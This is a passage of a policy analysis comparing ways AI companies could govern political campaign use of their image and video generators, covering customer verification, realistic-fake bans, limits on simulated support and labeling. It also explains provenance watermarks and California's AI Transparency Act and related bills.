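The company can see each account's name and payment details, the instructions and pictures the user supplies, the finished clips and how many there are. It cannot see the manager's text message, the $800 payment or where the clips go after the user downloads them.

Sometimes a customer reveals its plans. FiscalNote, which supplies data to lobbyists, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT for politics. In 2023 OpenAI told the company that it could not advertise this use, Semafor reported.

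Otherwise the company has to find rare violations among many ordinary questions. In its October study, Anthropic found that about 0.51 percent of US conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting, and 0.002 percent broke its election rules. On Election Day the share about elections or voting rose above 5 percent, and most of those users were looking for information, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

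If both October figures describe the same set of conversations, 100,000 election conversations would contain about 390 violations. A filter that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag about 350 violations and 1,000 conversations that broke no rules. A company that suspends accounts on suspicion, as Anthropic's policy now allows, would therefore need a person to check flagged conversations before it suspended anyone.

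### Barring or verifying political customers

A company could refuse campaigns and consultants as customers, or let them make campaign material only after they prove who they are. Companies already verify some customers in other fields. Anthropic has programs through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, Rijo reported. OpenAI gives verified security workers access to its most advanced models for defending computer systems, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Similarly, a company could ask a political committee for its public registration number and, in return, let it make labeled campaign videos.

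This rule would cover a staffer who uses a campaign account and a consultancy that signs up under its own name. It would miss hobbyists and volunteers, and usually paid creators, because they use personal accounts. It would also miss a staffer who used a personal account.

Public records would help a company find some of its political customers. In the 2026 cycle, 39 candidates for Congress and about 30 political action committees and parties reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Two of the candidates said they had used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. But if a consultant pays for the subscription, the campaign's report may show only a payment to the consultant.

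A ban would hurt the poorest campaigns most. A Senate candidate can leave AI ads to a super PAC, as consultants expected more campaigns to do before the election. A school board candidate who writes her own leaflets would lose the tool. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that it makes no sense to let a campaign use ChatGPT to develop an early-childhood education policy but not to write a post promoting it.

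Verification addresses much of this objection if it is free and quick. Unlike the other designs, it also confirms that an account belongs to a candidate, so the company can safely let her clone her own voice, for instance to deliver a speech in Spanish.

Exemptions for certain kinds of customers are easy to exploit. OpenAI's 2023 ban on campaigning made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns," according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. FiscalNote adopted the same phrase when it corrected its press release, even though its customers included professional lobbyists.

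A company could include the hobbyist by verifying every user, but people who mock local officials may have good reasons to stay anonymous. California law may also prevent it. SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, bars AI providers from making access "contingent upon a user providing personal information" beyond what compliance with the state's AI transparency law strictly requires (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). Read literally, the provision could stop a company from requiring an email address, so a court might interpret it more narrowly. A volunteer's passport is certainly personal information, though a committee's registration number probably isn't.

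### Covering anyone who works for a campaign

A company could apply its campaign rules to anyone who acts for a campaign, is paid by one or makes something because one asked, regardless of who the customer is. It could borrow its definitions from coordination law. The rules would then cover volunteers, paid creators, consultancies and staffers, but not hobbyists, even if the campaign later reposted their clips.

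OpenAI already bans campaign messaging for every user, so this test would add little to that ban. It would be more useful as the basis for a disclosure rule. A company could require anyone making political content for a campaign to tell viewers that the campaign asked or paid for it. In a federal race, that would go further than the law, which does not require the paid creator to disclose the $800.

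The company cannot see most of these relationships, but before generating a video of a candidate, it could ask users whether they are working for a campaign or have been paid or asked to make the video. If the company later learned that an answer was false, it would have a clear reason to close the account.

Dishonest users would lie, but the truth sometimes comes out through spending reports, complaints or reporters, as it did with the creators whom Tom Steyer's campaign paid in California. The threat of losing an account also works better on professionals, because a consultancy that has built its production around one account has a lot to lose, while a volunteer can open another the next day.

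Covering everyone a campaign has asked is harder to justify. A volunteer may not know whether "we could use something about the parks" counts as a request, or whether the person who said it had authority to speak for the campaign. The FEC can investigate such questions, at least when it has enough members, but an AI company's support staff cannot. A company would do better to start with paid people, because payment is easier to define and leaves records.

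### One content rule for everyone

Schneier and Sanders, in *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads?*, argued that the content of a political message and how it spreads matter more than how someone made it. A company could take the same view and forbid everyone to make realistic depictions of a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. All five people would break this rule, and the company could tell from the instructions and the clip, without knowing who they worked for.

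A rule that covers only candidates would miss the Fort Bend County video, which showed synthetic residents. Extending the rule to every identifiable person would cover a resident whose face the creator had copied, but not an invented face. The rule would also miss some fakes that people make by combining several companies' tools.

Satire is the main difficulty, because Charlie Curran's Batman film also gives a real mayor a photographic face and invented behavior. OpenAI has partly solved a related problem. Its tools now produce cartoon-like illustrations when users ask for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting. OpenAI says this preserves room for social commentary. A company could do the same with images of candidates, so the hobbyist could still make a cartoon of the mayor selling swings from a market stall.

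This would still limit satirists, since part of the joke in Curran's film is that it looks like an expensive Hollywood movie. Another option is to allow realistic satire if it carries a clear label or if the scene is plainly absurd. Anthropic's policy has such an exemption, but Google's advertising rule on public figures does not. The exemption is better for satire, but people can crop out the label, and the company would have to judge what counts as absurd.

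Republicans might object that the rule would fall mostly on them, since most of the AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count were pro-Republican. But the rule would cover only realistic fakes, and many of those ads contained none. A company could test its neutrality by requesting the same scene with a Democrat and with a Republican, and publish how often its generator refused each. The company would also have to judge only whether the scene took place, not whether a candidate's policy claims are true.

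### Targeting volume and simulated support

AI companies are best placed to detect bulk use. They can see when a customer connects a model to a tool that sends messages automatically, which OpenAI forbids for campaign content. A rule against bulk campaign messages would cover the consultancy's 300 variations. It would not cover the other four people, who each made one clip, and it would be hard to enforce against a consultancy that divided the work among 30 accounts.

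It is hard to judge scale from one conversation. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers for the Washington Post, which had asked for them on behalf of a female veteran running for office. In September it refused the same request. When the Post asked for an email seeking donations to a candidate, ChatGPT sometimes wrote it and sometimes refused on the same day. Schneier and Sanders had predicted that voluntary policies would be "inconsistently devised and enforced." OpenAI later set up an election "war room" to watch for violations of its terms and misbehavior by its models (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

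The best argument against a rule on volume is that much bulk messaging is honest. A city council candidate may want to send her own views to 2,000 parents in five languages. She may not be able to afford that without AI, while well-funded opponents can pay people to write their messages.

A company can protect a supporter by restricting fake support rather than the volume of content. Voters can tell who is behind 200 letters signed by the candidate, but not who is behind 200 comments from invented residents. The company can often see the difference in the instructions, such as a request for 200 comments in the voices of different neighbors. The new section on deceptive campaigns in Anthropic's policy takes this approach. Anthropic explained that it covers hiding who is behind a message and amplifying content through fake accounts, whether the purpose is political or commercial. Because the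 same rule applies to fake restaurant reviews, it is also easier to defend as politically neutral.

Enforcing such a rule means looking for patterns across many users' conversations, which reduces their privacy. A company could limit the intrusion by having software count similar requests first and letting staff read conversations only when the count is unusually high. The company would still miss some simulated trends, because it cannot see whether 50 accounts on a social platform are posting clips made by one account on its generator.

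### Passing on the label

A company could also require users to keep the AI label on anything they share and to tell any campaign that receives the file how they made it. This would cover all five people, though the hobbyist who only posts the clip publicly would have no campaign to tell. The volunteer would have to add a sentence to the email such as "I made this with AI, and the mayor never said it."

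That sentence could matter a great deal in court, because several of the laws that might apply to a campaign, including defamation law and California's AB 972, depend on what its staff knew. A campaign that had received the email could not claim that it took the clip for a leaked recording. The notice would therefore change the campaign's legal position, even though the contract would bind only the user.

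The company would rarely learn whether the user sent the notice, and a campaign that didn't want to know could ask supporters not to tell it. But users can comply easily, especially if the company supplies a short text file with every download. Private notice also suits satire better than a visible label, because the campaign learns that the clip is synthetic without anything on screen to spoil the joke.

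Campaigns could adopt the same practice themselves by refusing files that arrive without an explanation. Voters can press them on it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Questions you should ask your candidates about GenAI* suggests asking what a candidate will do if a group of supporters uses AI to produce false information, and whether the candidate will condemn it.

### How the designs compare

The table shows how each design would apply to the five people in the example.

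| Person | Bar or verify political customers | Cover people working for a campaign | Ban realistic fakes | Target bulk or simulated support | Pass on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Must keep the label |
| Volunteer asked by the campaign | Not covered | Covered, but the company can't see the request | Covered | Not covered | Must tell the campaign |
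| Paid creator | Usually missed | Covered; spending reports may reveal the payment | Covered | Not covered | Must tell the campaign |
| Consultancy | Covered if it signs up under its own name | Covered; easiest to detect | Covered | Covered | Must tell its client |
| Campaign staffer | Covered on a campaign account | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Must keep the label when posting |

The content rule is the strongest starting point because it covers everyone and relies on things the company can see. It doesn't address hidden payments or fake crowds, so a company should also ban simulated support and require users who are paid to make content to disclose their client. Barring political customers is the weakest option because it stops honest campaigns and misses most of the people who make content for them.

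Users can avoid any of these rules by switching to a foreign or downloadable model, as the super PAC behind the Phillips chatbot planned to do, according to The Verge. A ban on all campaign work gives every campaign a reason to switch, while a ban on realistic fakes gives a reason only to people who want to make them. Those are the people a company most wants to stop, but honest users would stay on its model, where its labels and other safeguards work.

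### Content credentials and watermarks

Provenance data can reach a campaign that the company's contract does not bind, because it travels with the file.

One kind is a content credential, a signed record in the file's metadata that can name the tool and list later edits. Many companies follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature reveals tampering with the record, but anyone can remove the record, as TechInformed explains. Platforms may also discard the record when they compress uploaded videos, and screen recordings never contain it.

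Another kind is a watermark, an invisible pattern in the image or sound itself. OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark in the images its tools generate. The watermark can survive a screenshot, while the metadata holds more information. OpenAI also has a public tool that checks images for both. C2PA's "durable" credentials use a watermark or a digital fingerprint to find a copy of the metadata record stored elsewhere.

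### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires AI companies to include provenance data. The Legislature later postponed the law's start to August 2, 2026, and its main duties take effect in stages.

| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
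| September 30, 2026 | SB 1000 extends these duties to anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California |
| January 1, 2027 | Large platforms must detect and show provenance data and may not knowingly remove it |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices get duties of their own |

The hidden mark must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," as far as technically feasible. The duties do not cover text, as National Law Review notes, so a script or a fake comment does not need a mark. Each violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

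SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that companies offer users the option of a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). That option would have helped supporters label their work.

The platform duties come from AB 853, a 2025 law, and apply to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. AB 853 banned platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content that people upload or that the platform distributes. AB 2713, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, extends the ban to content that people download. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, argued that labels fail when content leaves the place where it was made, according to a legislative analysis published by CalMatters (2026).

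Campaigns often get supporters' clips by downloading them. If a supporter generates the clip of the mayor in March 2027 and posts it on Instagram, Instagram must detect the mark, tell viewers that AI made the clip and name the system. When a campaign employee downloads the clip, Instagram may not knowingly remove the mark. If the employee then uploads it to Facebook, Facebook must also detect the mark and inform viewers. California's label law for political ads would not require the campaign to label the clip, because the supporter published it first, but viewers could still learn that AI made it.

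That chain can break in several places. The employee might record the screen instead of downloading the file, or edit the clip in a program that drops the metadata. Platforms can ignore provenance data that doesn't follow widely adopted standards, so they may not have to read one company's private watermark. The ban on stripping provenance data applies only to the extent technically feasible. A platform might also challenge its duties under Section 230, as X did with AB 2655, although showing what a file contains looks less like an editorial decision than removing a post.

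Starting January 1, 2027, the law will also prohibit websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing a system that does not place the required marks, according to Mayer Brown (2025). This could make unmarked models harder to find, but unmarked copies that people already have will keep working, and someone with the skill to alter a downloaded model may still be able to turn off its marking.

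### What provenance data can prove

An intact mark is good evidence of which system made or altered a file, and when. In a coordination case, the date could help show whether a clip existed before the campaign's request, though the recorded time may be that of a later alteration.

A video without a mark may still be fake, since an old model may have made it or someone may have removed the mark. The mark also doesn't show that a video is deceptive, because a harmless picture of a park at sunset carries the same kind of mark as the mayor's invented promise.

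Provenance data also does not show who asked for a video or who paid for it. The California law keeps users out of the standard record by defining "system provenance data" as information that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. The public checking tools may show someone's personal information only if that person has agreed, after a warning that they cannot withdraw it from copies already in circulation. These limits protect satirists from angry officials, but they also make it easier for a consultant to pose as a fan.

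If the AI company has kept its records, it could probably match the unique identifier to an account in response to a court order, and an investigator could then identify the person who generated the clip. In the volunteer example, the records would lead to the volunteer's account but not to the manager's request, which was in a text message that the AI company never saw.
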